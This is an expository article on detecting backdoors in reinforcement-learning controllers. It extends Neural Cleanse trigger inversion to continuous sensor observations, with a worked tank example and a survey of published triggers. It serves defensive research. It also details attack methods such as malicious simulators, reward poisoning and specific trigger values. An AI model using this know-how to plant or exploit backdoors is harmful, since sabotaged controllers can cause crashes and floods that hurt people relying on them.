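# Reverse-Engineering Backdoor Triggers in Reinforcement-Learning Controllers with Continuous Observations

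## Backdoored controllers and the original trigger search for image classifiers

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that someone plants during or after training and that appears only when the network's input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Trigger inversion, also called trigger reverse-engineering, is the attempt to recover the trigger from the finished network by using optimization to search for an input change that produces the suspected behavior. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where the trigger is typically a small patch of pixels. In controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the input is often a vector of sensor readings, and the trigger can be a range of values that a working sensor may report during normal operation.

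### A controller and its vocabulary

For example, suppose a small neural network sets the outlet valve of a water tank once a second, and nobody controls the inflow. The network receives an observation made up of four numbers: the water level, the inflow rate, the water temperature and the current valve position. It outputs an action, which is a valve opening between 0 and 1. The trained network, which maps an observation to an action, is the policy. When it runs a physical tank, it is the controller.

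Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After every action, the environment (here, the simulated tank) returns a numerical reward. In this example, the reward is minus the distance in meters between the water level and a target of two meters, so a level of 2.3 gives a reward of −0.3. One simulated run, say ten minutes or 600 steps, is called a rollout, and its total reward is the return. A policy that stays five centimeters off target on average has a return of −30. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, and most papers shrink later rewards a little with a discount factor.

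Many training algorithms fit a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the return still to come. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave the first demonstration of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning by attacking an algorithm of this type. The algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the critic's estimate for that situation, and makes the action more likely if the return was higher. A finished controller runs without its critic, so a seller may not include it. The critic is worth asking for because it learned from the same rewards as the policy, including any that an attacker falsified.

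### What counts as a backdoor

Suppose the tank policy holds the level well in every test, except that it shuts the valve whenever the temperature reads between 41.0 and 41.5 degrees and the inflow is high. The observations that meet both conditions form a trigger region.

Kiourti and colleagues express the attacker's aims as three conditions. In these conditions, π\* is a cleanly trained policy, π̃ is the backdoored policy, E is the ordinary environment, Ẽ is the same environment with the trigger present, and R is the expected return.

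- |R(π\*, E) − R(π̃, E)| < ε₁. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy performs about as well as a clean one.
- R(π\*, E) − R(π̃, Ẽ) is as large as the attacker can make it. With the trigger, performance collapses.
- |R(π\*, E) − R(π\*, Ẽ)| < ε₂. The trigger leaves a clean policy more or less unaffected.

The condition on the clean policy separates a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. If a reading of 41 degrees disrupted every tank controller, there would be no reason to suspect an attacker. But π\* appears in all three lines, and the buyer of a suspect policy rarely has a clean policy to compare it against.

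Published definitions disagree about whether the unmodified task can produce a triggered input. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, require triggered states to fall outside the set of states that the task produces. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a trigger more broadly, as any yes-or-no property of the input. The property may hold for inputs that no attacker has touched, and the backdoor need not produce the same output every time. One of their examples is a text classifier that rates every review containing a certain name as positive. They note that such inputs have to be rare, because the ordinary task and the backdoor call for different outputs on them. The tank trigger fits this broader definition, as does any in-distribution trigger, meaning one made of observations that the unmodified environment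 can produce.

### How a buyer comes to hold one, and what the buyer can check

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Plan2Cleanse* that practitioners increasingly use pre-trained policies from vendors and public repositories because training a policy takes a great deal of simulated experience and tuning. An outside trainer can alter all the observations, actions and rewards that pass between the policy and its environment. Someone can also tamper with a good network after training and post it as an improved version.

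Training in-house removes only some of the risk. Kiourti and colleagues considered a client who trains in an environment built by an adversary, who controls observations and rewards but cannot change the policy's actions. Rathbun and colleagues developed an attack that works without control of the rewards. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return states, while the user's code computes the reward. Their malicious simulator occasionally shows the trigger during training. If the policy then fails to take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator executes random actions for several steps, and the resulting poor return trains the policy to take the attacker's action. The backdoor carried over to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at an intersection when the trigger appeared. Training code can also introduce a backdoor. Bagdasaryan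 and Shmatikov planted backdoors in classifiers by changing only the code that computes the training loss, without seeing the data or the resulting model.

Ordinary acceptance tests will not catch a good backdoor, because it leaves ordinary performance unchanged. A defender's other options depend on what came with the policy, and papers differ widely in what they assume. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the defender the policy's weights, the critic, a clean environment for testing, and enough computing power to fine-tune the policy but not to train a new one. The defender does not know the trigger, the action it causes or how the attacker changed the rewards, and has no access to the training process. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes the critic. *Plan2Cleanse* removes the weights too, leaving a black box that the defender can query only inside a simulator.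 *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has downloaded the final policy and lacks the resources for any retraining. For robots that act on camera images and written instructions, *TMT* (2026) allows trusted recordings of trigger-free runs and access to the network's internal activations, but no triggered examples or clean reference policy.

Access to the controller's weights makes the largest practical difference. It lets a defender compute how the action responds to a small change in each sensor reading, which is the information gradient-based trigger inversion uses. A defender without the weights has to try inputs and observe the results. It is fairly safe to assume that the defender has a simulator, because developers of safety-critical systems already stress-test policies in one before release, though the malicious-simulator attack is a reason to check who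 wrote it.

### The Neural Cleanse search

Most later work on trigger inversion starts from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019), a method for image classifiers. The method assumes that the defender has the trained network and a set of correctly labeled clean images.

A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one per class, and moving an arbitrary image into another class's region normally takes a large change. In a backdoored classifier, stamping the trigger on any image moves it into the target class's region, so the smallest change that moves *every* image there can be no larger than the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed keeps the trigger small, so reaching the target class should take a much smaller change than reaching the other classes.

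To look for the shortcut, the method stamps a candidate trigger onto a clean image x:

$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

Here p is a pattern of pixel colors, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1, the image stays the same where m is 0, and values in between blend the two. Real attacks mostly use masks of zeros and ones, but allowing values in between lets the optimizer change the mask smoothly.

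For a suspected target class y, the search then adjusts m and p together to minimize

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

where f is the classifier and ℓ is the classification error towards class y (cross-entropy, in the original). That term is small when the stamped images all land in class y. The other term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is simply the number of pixels covered. The weight λ sets the trade between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the run so that more than 99% of the clean images still ended up in class y.

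Each such search produces a candidate trigger for one class. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so they repeat the search for every class. Even a clean network yields a candidate for each class, so the defender considers a network backdoored only if one candidate's mask is unusually small compared with the others.

### Ten classes, worked through

Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation to decide which masks are suspiciously small. They find the median mask size, compute each mask size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. They then multiply this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of a class is its mask size's distance from the median mask size, divided by this scaled figure. A class with an index above 2 is an outlier, and it counts as backdoored only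 if its mask is smaller than the median.

The mask sizes below, in pixels, are invented for illustration.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 94 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 102 | 6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 16 | 80 | 6.35 |
| 4 | 110 | 14 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 91 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 79 | 17 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 105 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 98 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 130 | 34 | 2.70 |

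The two middle mask sizes are 94 and 98, so the median is 96. The ten distances from the median, sorted, are 2, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14, 17, 34 and 80. Their median is 8.5, which scales to 12.6. Class 3 is 80 pixels below the median mask size, so its score is 80 / 12.6, or about 6.3, and the test flags it as the target of a backdoor. Class 9 also has a score above 2, but the test does not flag it because its mask is unusually large.

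Using the mean and standard deviation would have put class 3 only 2.7 standard deviations out, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation but barely changes the median.

In the original experiments, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The recovered triggers did not always closely match the planted ones. For a traffic-sign classifier, the planted square covered 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and was in the same place. For one face-recognition network, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one had a size of 311 and was elsewhere in the image, but it still activated the backdoor. This mismatch can occur because the objective rewards the smallest change that activates the backdoor, which may not be the attacker's pattern.

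The threshold of 2 can also produce many false alarms. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes fall that far below the median. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, that would be about 29 false alarms, and Wang and colleagues report 23. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also reports that the threshold sometimes produces very high false positive rates.

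Researchers still use the method. In *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues used it as one of two standard detection baselines against a new attack on pretrained image encoders. It has worked less well on policies, and Kiourti and colleagues reported as early as 2019 that defenses built for classifiers did not transfer.

### Four assumptions

Neural Cleanse needs a finite list of target classes because it runs the trigger search once per class and then looks for outliers among the results. This outlier test works only if most classes are clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the test stopped working reliably, even though each search still found its trigger. The test also fails when there are only two classes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep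 Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, proved that the anomaly index is then always 0.67, because the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, both distances from it are equal, and the ratio reduces to 1 / 1.4826. A controller that only opens or shuts a valve would therefore pass the test even if it were backdoored. A controller that sets the valve opening anywhere between 0 and 1 has no finite list of classes to search.

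It also assumes that one pattern works on every input. The same m and p must move every clean image into class y, which rules out a backdoor that responds only to images from certain classes. Wang and colleagues could handle that case by searching every pair of source and target classes, but the computation grows with the number of classes. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) showed that inversion methods of this type fail to detect triggers that are not fixed patterns, such as a change in an image's overall style. A trigger region poses a similar difficulty, because many different observations satisfy it and the change that moves the tank's readings into the region depends on where they start.

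The method also requires the planted trigger to be smaller than any natural shortcut, meaning any change that pushes inputs into a class because the network has correctly learned what that class looks like. If the mask for class 3 in the table had come out at 75 pixels instead of 16, its index would be 1.7 and the method would miss the backdoor. This happened in the traffic-sign experiments once the planted square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The search can also return a false trigger, which changes the network's behavior even though no backdoor was planted. *Pick your Poison (2023)* describes a search on a network trained on small photographs that returned something resembling an actual airplane for a class that nobody had poisoned, and stamping it on other pictures made the network classify them as airplanes. Network depth matters as well. Qiu and colleagues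 kept the planted trigger at 3.5% of the image, well within the method's intended range, and tried four large architectures on two datasets. The method distinguished clean networks from backdoored ones in one of the eight combinations.

The size assumption looks even weaker for sensor readings. Replacing the tank's level reading with a value near the brim will make any competent policy open the valve wide. Changing one number out of four can therefore move the action to its extreme even when the policy is working correctly.

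Finally, Neural Cleanse tests inputs one at a time. A single stamped image is enough to show a backdoor's effect on a classifier, because the classifier's answer to one picture doesn't affect the next, but a controller's actions change its later observations. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish instant triggers, which fit in a single observation, from sequential triggers, which unfold over several steps. A search over single observations cannot represent the sequential type. The damage also takes time to appear. A wrong valve setting does nothing to the tank in one second but floods the room if it lasts several minutes. Guo and colleagues saw this delay in simulated contests between two robots, where the victim's accumulated reward revealed the backdoor only after about 40 steps.

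## What published triggers in state vectors look like

Published attacks on policies are the best available guide to what a trigger search has to find. Most use simulated tasks simple enough that the trigger can be written out in full, as a coordinate and a number or as a set of ranges. Whether the environment can produce the trigger by itself greatly affects the search.

### Triggers the environment can and cannot produce

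Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, distinguish in-distribution triggers from simple triggers, which are patterns the environment cannot produce. Their example is a policy that plays the video game Breakout from four numbers: the ball's speed, direction and location, and the paddle's location. An in-distribution trigger could be the ball having one particular speed, direction and location, with the paddle anywhere. Ordinary play can produce that observation, so the trigger can appear without anyone tampering with the input.

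One published trigger, for a policy that plays the game Boxing by reading the console's memory, multiplies every number in memory by ten and keeps the remainder after division by 255. The policy scored 52 on average without the trigger and −66 with it. The altered numbers depend on what is happening in the game, so a search that only adds a constant vector or overwrites a few coordinates could not reproduce this trigger.

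One in-distribution trigger appears in LavaWorld, a grid maze in which the policy must reach a goal square without stepping in lava. The policy sees a window of 7 by 7 squares with three numbers per square, 147 in all. Each maze has a long river of lava and a separate strip of three lava squares. When the strip and the river form a cross or a T, the backdoored policy walks into the strip. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern, and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. The trigger is the position of the strip relative to the river. No single coordinate identifies it, because lava is common and the cross can appear in different parts of the window.

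In-distribution triggers also have to be rare, as shown by Ashcraft and Karra's policy for Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a fleeing one. The policy's trigger is being one step away from completing the circle, which the backdoored agent then avoids doing. Successful hunts normally reach that point, so an ordinary acceptance test would show the agent failing at its job. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) therefore also requires that the triggering conditions be exceedingly rare in normal operation and that the attacker be able to bring them about on purpose.

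Vyas and colleagues' own example complicates the definition of an in-distribution trigger. In the image version of Breakout, their trigger is a missing tile in the wall. A defense that strips unusual components out of each image removed a white square in the corner but left the missing tile in place. They call the trigger in-distribution because it looks plausible, but also say that the game's mechanics make it practically impossible. Under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, it would be a simple trigger. Evidently, an observation can have a normal value on every coordinate even if the environment never produces it.

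*Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Jiang, Liu and Kong, makes much the same division for physical machines. "Active" backdoors respond to observations outside the normal state space, so the attacker has to falsify a reading. "Passive" backdoors respond to states the machine can reach without sensor tampering. The paper's example of an active trigger is a false vertical acceleration reading in a self-driving car. Vertical acceleration readings are mostly gravity, and the driving task hardly needs them.

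### One coordinate set to one value

Most published triggers are much simpler than a lava cross. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of attacks use simple hand-picked triggers, often a boundary or midpoint value on a coordinate chosen arbitrarily or at random. These are replacement triggers, which overwrite only the chosen coordinates, just as a Neural Cleanse mask of zeros and ones does with pixels. *TooBadRL* places its own triggers on the coordinate that most influences the policy's output, whereas the gravity reading has almost no legitimate influence on it. A defender therefore has to search both the important and the unimportant sensors.

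*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the largest published list, with 53 backdoor designs for 11 simulated tasks. In 22 of them, one policy carries several of the listed backdoors, each with its own coordinate and action. The other 31 designs each have a distinct trigger, and none requires two coordinates to take particular values at once. The table below compares these triggers with the limits built into the tasks. Coordinates are numbered from zero.

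| Task | Triggers (coordinate = value) | Position in the normal range |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 = −4.8, 1 = 100, 2 = −0.42, 3 = −100 | All 4 beyond what a running episode produces |
| Acrobot | 0, 1, 2 and 3 = 1, 4 = 12.57, 5 = 28.27 | All 6 at the maximum |
| Lunar Lander | 0 = 1.5, 2 = −5, 4 = 3.14, 6 = 0 | All 4 at a limit |
| MountainCar | 0 = −0.07, 1 = 0.07 | 1 inside, 1 at the maximum |
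| Pendulum | 1 = −1, 2 = 8, 2 = −8 | All 3 at a limit |
| Bipedal Walker | 0 = 3.14, 1 = 5 | Both at the maximum |
| Half Cheetah, Hopper, Reacher | 5 or −5 on two coordinates each | All 6 far outside normal values |
| Predator-prey, WorldCom | 4 = 0 and 5 = 0 in each | All 4 inside |

By this count, 26 of the 31 triggers lie at or beyond the edge of the normal range. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, coordinate 0 is the cart's position. An episode ends when the cart is 2.4 units from the center, so −4.8 is twice as far out as a running policy ever gets. (The table's caption gives the value as −10, which is out of reach as well.)

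Triggers like these are easy to find. Without using gradients, a defender could set each coordinate to its lowest and then its highest value and watch the action, which takes 8 trials for CartPole and 48 for the 24 readings of Bipedal Walker. Where a reading has no formal limit, as with CartPole's velocities, a very large number will do. Recovering such triggers therefore doesn't show that a search method could find one spanning half a degree of water temperature in the middle of the scale. A method that considers only values seen in clean rollouts would miss the CartPole triggers, although a range check on the inputs would block them.

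A value at the edge of its range can be common. Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself upward, starts each episode hanging almost straight down, where the cosines in coordinates 0 and 2 are both close to 1. Coordinate 6 of Lunar Lander records whether one leg touches the ground, and it is 0 for the whole flight. A trigger that sets this coordinate to 0 during flight therefore leaves the policy's input unchanged.

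The MountainCar trigger at 0.07 has a different flaw, because a competent clean policy would take the same action as the backdoor. The task is to rock a weak car out of a valley, and the standard solution is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving. Coordinate 1 is the velocity, 0.07 is full speed to the right, and the backdoor's action is to accelerate to the right. A search might well return this trigger, but that would not show whether anyone had planted it.

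In Pendulum, overwriting a single coordinate can produce an impossible observation. Coordinates 0 and 1 are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle. A sine of −1 occurs naturally whenever the pendulum is horizontal on one side, but the cosine is then 0. If an attacker overwrites the sine with −1 while the cosine is still 0.9, the pair matches no angle. The same trigger value can therefore occur naturally or require a falsified sensor, depending on the other coordinates.

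### Ranges of speed and spacing in traffic

The clearest published example of a trigger region comes from traffic control. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated 230-meter ring road with 21 vehicles, one of which is an autonomous car whose policy smooths out traffic jams. On a single lane, the policy observes the positions and speeds of its own car and the car ahead. Each trigger is a combination of the autonomous car's speed, the leading car's speed and the gap between them.

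For one backdoor, meant to cause a crash for an insurance claim, the region is centered on a speed of 4.02 meters per second for the autonomous car, 1.99 meters per second for the car in front, and a gap of 2.36 meters. The autonomous car is then little more than a second from a collision and should brake, but the backdoored policy accelerates at about 0.66 meters per second squared.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker drove the leading car at 2.2 meters per second for one second. The readings were then 3.99, 2.23 and 2.17, near but not at the center of the region, and the autonomous car accelerated and crashed. A clean policy in the same situation braked hard. The attack worked in all 20 randomly initialized simulations. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one.

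None of the three readings is extreme, and neither is their combination. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average of the genuine data after adjusting for how much the variables spread and move together. The crash trigger is at a distance of 8.8, and the trigger for a second backdoor, which restarts the traffic jam, is centered at 15.48. Both are inside the boundary that encloses 99% of genuine samples, which is at 26.98. Two detection methods that look for unusual groups in the data also failed to separate 800 trigger samples from 80,000 genuine ones.

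A combination of ordinary values can still be rare. If a trigger needs three readings to fall into certain ranges, and each does so independently 5% of the time, all three would coincide on average once in 8,000 steps, or about every two and a quarter hours for a controller that acts every second. Real readings are correlated, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but a short acceptance test could easily miss the region.

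The shape of the trigger region depends on which variables represent the traffic. In terms of speeds and gap, the region is a compact cluster. But the raw observation contains positions, and the gap is the difference between two of them. The trigger can therefore occur anywhere on the ring as long as the cars are the right distance apart, so it can't be described by a range on either position.

The policy's response also varies across the region. On a two-lane version of the road, the policy observes five vehicles, but the trigger still involves only two cars in one lane. Its center is at speeds of 4.49 and 2.37 meters per second and a gap of 2.56 meters, where the intended acceleration is 0.69. In the test, the readings were 3.80, 1.81 and 2.08, and the car accelerated at only 0.09. It still crashed because it accelerated when a clean policy would have braked at 0.98. An acceleration of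 0.09 does not look malicious in isolation, so a search only for extreme actions would miss it.

There seems to be no published case of a backdoored control policy for a power grid or a building. The published attacks on power systems target networks that inform decisions. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in a forecasting model used to operate a distribution grid, and trained a second network to generate the trigger. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) describes an attack on a network that identifies faulty lines. The attack accounts for the grid's structure and physical laws. If altered measurements are physically consistent with one another, comparing sensors may not expose them. A similar constraint could apply to attacks on a grid controller, but neither study tests a controller.

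### Triggers that another agent acts out

In a contest between two policies, the victim observes the opponent's body. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used this in *BACKDOORL* to activate a backdoor without tampering with the victim's input. They trained simulated four-legged and two-legged robots for four contests, including a race and a form of sumo wrestling. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a number of steps, after which the victim acts to lose as quickly as possible.

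| Contest | Victim's win rate without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% |

In two-legged Run to Goal, most of the games the victim no longer won became ties. Its losses also fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, so a defender who counted only losses would have concluded that the trigger helped the victim.

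Longer triggers generally worked better. In a separate test on four-legged Run to Goal, the victim won 40.9% of games after a five-step trigger, 31.7% after ten steps and 5.0% after a hundred. Other movements also worked, such as a bent left arm. The two-legged robots have 17 joints, so specifying a ten-step pose exactly would take at least 170 joint readings, although the behavior is easy to describe in words. The victim's network has a memory, and the victim continues to fail after the opponent starts moving again. By the time the victim falls over, the current observation may contain no trace of the trigger.

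Other papers use similar triggers. *Fox in the Henhouse* also has an opponent set off the backdoor through its own moves, and adds a small network that decides when to make them. Training penalizes this network for each step spent on trigger moves, so the trigger tends to appear briefly and when it is most useful. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) uses a special driving behavior to trigger a backdoored traffic-light controller. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the triggers are the paths of one or more nearby vehicles. The training data for this attack include similar paths that must not activate the backdoor. This should give the trigger a sharp boundary, so a search might find little sign of the trigger even when it comes close.

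*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) uses the most general form of trigger, which can depend on a finite memory of past observations as well as the current one.

### Falsified sensors and steered states

An attacker can present a trigger by changing either what a sensor reports or what is physically there. A changed report can sometimes be detected. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the next observation of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from the last observation and action. When the reported state was too far from the prediction, their defense gave the policy the predicted state instead. For one backdoored policy, the average return was 2,994 without an attack and 998 when the trigger appeared in one step out of twenty. With the defense running, it was 3,113 under the same attack.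 The same kind of check would detect a false cart position of −4.8, since no cart can jump that far in one step. If the trigger is a real slow car ahead, there is no false reading to detect, because the car obeys the laws of motion.

Physical attackers usually control only part of the observation. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a real wheeled robot that steers by a camera image and 36 laser distance readings. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but could not control the distance readings. Three earlier attack methods produced the behavior the attacker intended in 21.3% to 57.0% of trials. A method that trained the policy on a family of patches reached 83.5%.

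None of these real-world attacks succeeds often enough to meet the 99% standard that Neural Cleanse sets for a candidate, so a search using that standard would reject their triggers. A candidate that works on a third of observations could still be a planted trigger whose effect depends on readings the attacker doesn't control.

The table sets out the main forms by how they can arise and what an attacker has to do.

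| Form | Example | Can it arise naturally? | Falsify a sensor or steer the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value on one coordinate | CartPole position at −4.8, from Ma and colleagues | Not if the value is out of range. Values such as Pendulum's top speed can. | Out-of-range values require a false reading. An attacker may be able to steer the system to the others. |
| Joint range on several coordinates | Two car speeds and a short gap, from Wang, Sarkar and colleagues | Yes, when the car ahead slows sharply | Steering is enough: the attacker drives the car ahead. |
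| Relation between coordinates | A lava strip crossing the river, from Ashcraft and Karra | Yes, in some maze layouts | Steering is enough if the attacker can arrange the surroundings. |
| Another agent's behavior | An opponent standing still, from Wang, Javed and colleagues | Yes, if an opponent stalls | Steering is enough: the attacker acts out the trigger. |

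## How the search problem changes for state-space triggers

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that moves every image into one class. A controller with continuous actions has no classes, and its readings come in different units. The search therefore needs a new objective, form for the candidate trigger, and measure of trigger size. Published work provides some of what is needed. The tank figures below are derived from stated assumptions and are not experimental results.

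Suppose the tank's level, inflow and temperature vary independently, and the defender standardizes each reading by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The results, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fourth reading, the valve position, plays no part. The normal policy opens the outlet by

$$a = 0.5 + 0.4\,z_1 + 0.1\,z_2$$

where any result below 0 means fully shut and any result above 1 means fully open. Temperature has no effect. The backdoor shuts the outlet whenever z₂ is between −1.1 and −0.9 and z₃ is between 1.9 and 2.1.

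The inflow is in its trigger range in 4.84% of states and the temperature in 1.09%, so both conditions hold in about one state in 1,900. The normal policy also shuts the outlet valve in 11% of states, mostly because the level is low, so a shut valve is not evidence of a backdoor.

### Objectives without a list of classes

The closest substitute for a target class is a target action. The defender picks an action a\*, such as a shut valve, and looks for a change T to the observation that minimizes

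$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \pi(T(x)) - a^* \rVert^2$$

where π is the policy, x is a clean observation, and the average runs over many of them. A continuous range contains infinitely many targets, so the defender needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful when the action comes within 0.05 of the target. At that tolerance, ten targets cover a valve opening between 0 and 1. A robot with six motors, each running from −1 to 1, needs at least 20⁶, or 64 million.

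Trying only the extremes reduces this to 2 targets for the valve and 64 for the robot. That would catch most published cases. Ma and colleagues list 15 single-trigger designs with continuous actions, of which 13 target a maximum torque or speed and 2 make the agent stay in place. Searching only the extremes could miss a backdoor like the one in the traffic study, which causes a crash with a mild acceleration.

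Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid choosing a target. They study networks that estimate continuous quantities from images, such as the direction of a person's gaze. They search for a small change to the images that minimizes the variance of the outputs across different images, and treat the value the outputs settle on as the suspected target. They also use an extra term to find a matching pattern in the network's last hidden layer.

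This works less well with a handful of sensors, because overwriting every reading the policy uses makes any policy's output constant. In the tank, replacing only the level reading with its mean cuts the standard deviation of the valve opening from 0.33 to 0.10. A variance search would favor that change whether or not the policy had a backdoor. The backdoor's action may also vary. *PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as one that switches from a winning policy to a failing one, and a failing policy can take a different action in every state.

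A second objective is to maximize the distance between the triggered action and the normal one:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \pi(T(x)) - \pi(x) \rVert^2$$

This needs no target and allows the harmful action to vary. But a working controller is supposed to act differently when its readings change. If the defender overwrites the tank's inflow and temperature with values in the trigger region, the opening moves by 0.50 on average. Overwriting the level with a very low value also moves it by 0.50, with no backdoor involved.

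A trusted reference would distinguish these cases. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that prices a financial option from five inputs, and uses a slower conventional pricing method as the reference. Its search maximizes the squared difference between the two prices. For the tank, an older hand-written controller could serve as the reference. If that controller followed the normal formula, its output would match the policy's when the level is falsified and differ by 0.42 on average when the trigger is present. Few buyers of a trained policy have a reference that good, since the policy's advantage is presumably that it behaves differently from the old controller.

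Yu and colleagues compare whole action distributions without searching for a trigger. They report that the tails of these distributions shift in backdoored policies even on clean inputs, but they leave continuous actions to future work.

The third objective is loss of return: the return without the candidate trigger minus the return with it. It measures harm directly and can be high even when each of the backdoor's actions looks innocent. *Plan2Cleanse* uses it as the search objective, and *BIRD* uses it to judge candidates found with the critic's help. This objective needs a simulator and a reward that covers the relevant harm. For example, a reward based only on water level would not reflect valve wear caused by a backdoor.

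Checking for a loss of return doesn't by itself rule out the tank's false trigger. If someone falsifies the level reading so that the tank always looks nearly empty, a clean policy shuts the outlet, the tank overflows, and the return collapses as it would under a real backdoor.

### Three ways to write down a candidate trigger

The simplest candidate is an additive perturbation, x′ = x + δ, where δ has one number per reading and is the same for every observation. Ashcraft and Karra give adding a constant as an example of a simple trigger. However, an additive perturbation is a poor fit for a narrow trigger region.

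For example, the shift δ = (−1, +2) for inflow and temperature moves an average state to the center of the region. But an observation ends up inside only if both readings started within 0.1 of their means, which happens 8% of the time for each reading and 0.6% for both. No other fixed shift does better, because this one already moves the most common starting values into the region. Even with a single reading, the region would have to be more than five standard deviations wide for a fixed shift to work from 99% of states.

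After this shift, the outlet would be shut in 17% of states. Nearly all of these closures come from the normal policy responding to a lower inflow reading. The backdoor contributes half a percentage point, which a defender could easily miss.

An attacker faces a related limit, because the policy receives only the shifted readings and has to distinguish them from natural ones. With a shift of (−1, +2), even the best possible test would misclassify about 13% of observations in an equal mixture of shifted and natural ones. A planted additive trigger therefore has to be large or affect a sensor whose readings normally vary little.

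A replacement trigger overwrites chosen readings:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot v$$

Each entry of m is 0 or 1, v holds the new values, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. This is the Neural Cleanse formula with readings instead of pixels, and *PolicyGuard* also describes triggers with a mask and a pattern over the state vector. Overwriting the tank's inflow with −1 and its temperature with 2 activates the backdoor from every state. *BIRD* allows the perturbation to vary with the state, which can achieve the same result because adding v − x to a reading overwrites it with v.

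Mask values between 0 and 1 help the optimizer in Neural Cleanse, but they help much less when the trigger region is narrow. With both mask values at 0.5 and the best choice of v, only 2.5% of states reach the tank's trigger region. The share rises to 47% at 0.9 and reaches 100% only at 1. An optimizer that starts with small mask values therefore gets almost no signal that it has chosen the right sensors. Blending two valid observations may also produce an impossible one. Wang and colleagues point out in *Stop-and-Go* that mixing plausible vehicle positions and speeds can produce an implausible traffic state.

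The third form is a box, which gives each reading a lower and an upper bound:

$$B = \{x : l_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{for every reading } i\}$$

Readings that don't matter have infinitely wide bounds. The defender now searches for the largest box in which nearly every observation produces the suspicious behavior. To test a box, the defender replaces the bounded readings in clean observations with random values from the box and counts how often the behavior appears.

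It is often easier to find one working point and then search outward from it. Suppose a search has found that the trigger works at inflow −1 and temperature 2. The defender sets the level one standard deviation above its mean, where the normal policy would open the outlet valve to 0.8, so a shut valve is easy to notice. The defender then raises the temperature until the valve reopens, which brackets the region's upper temperature edge. If the bracket is one standard deviation wide, halving it ten times locates the edge to within a thousandth of a standard deviation. The region has four edges, so locating them all takes about 40 queries. This method assumes that the region has no gaps.

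A defender can calculate from a box how often the trigger would occur naturally, which isn't possible from a single point. In the tank, the recovered bounds would give the rate of one state in 1,900. Image classifiers also provide evidence that a backdoor responds to more than the exact pattern its attacker planted. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes a network with one planted 3-by-3-pixel trigger. Repeated searches from different random starts recovered a continuous set of working triggers.

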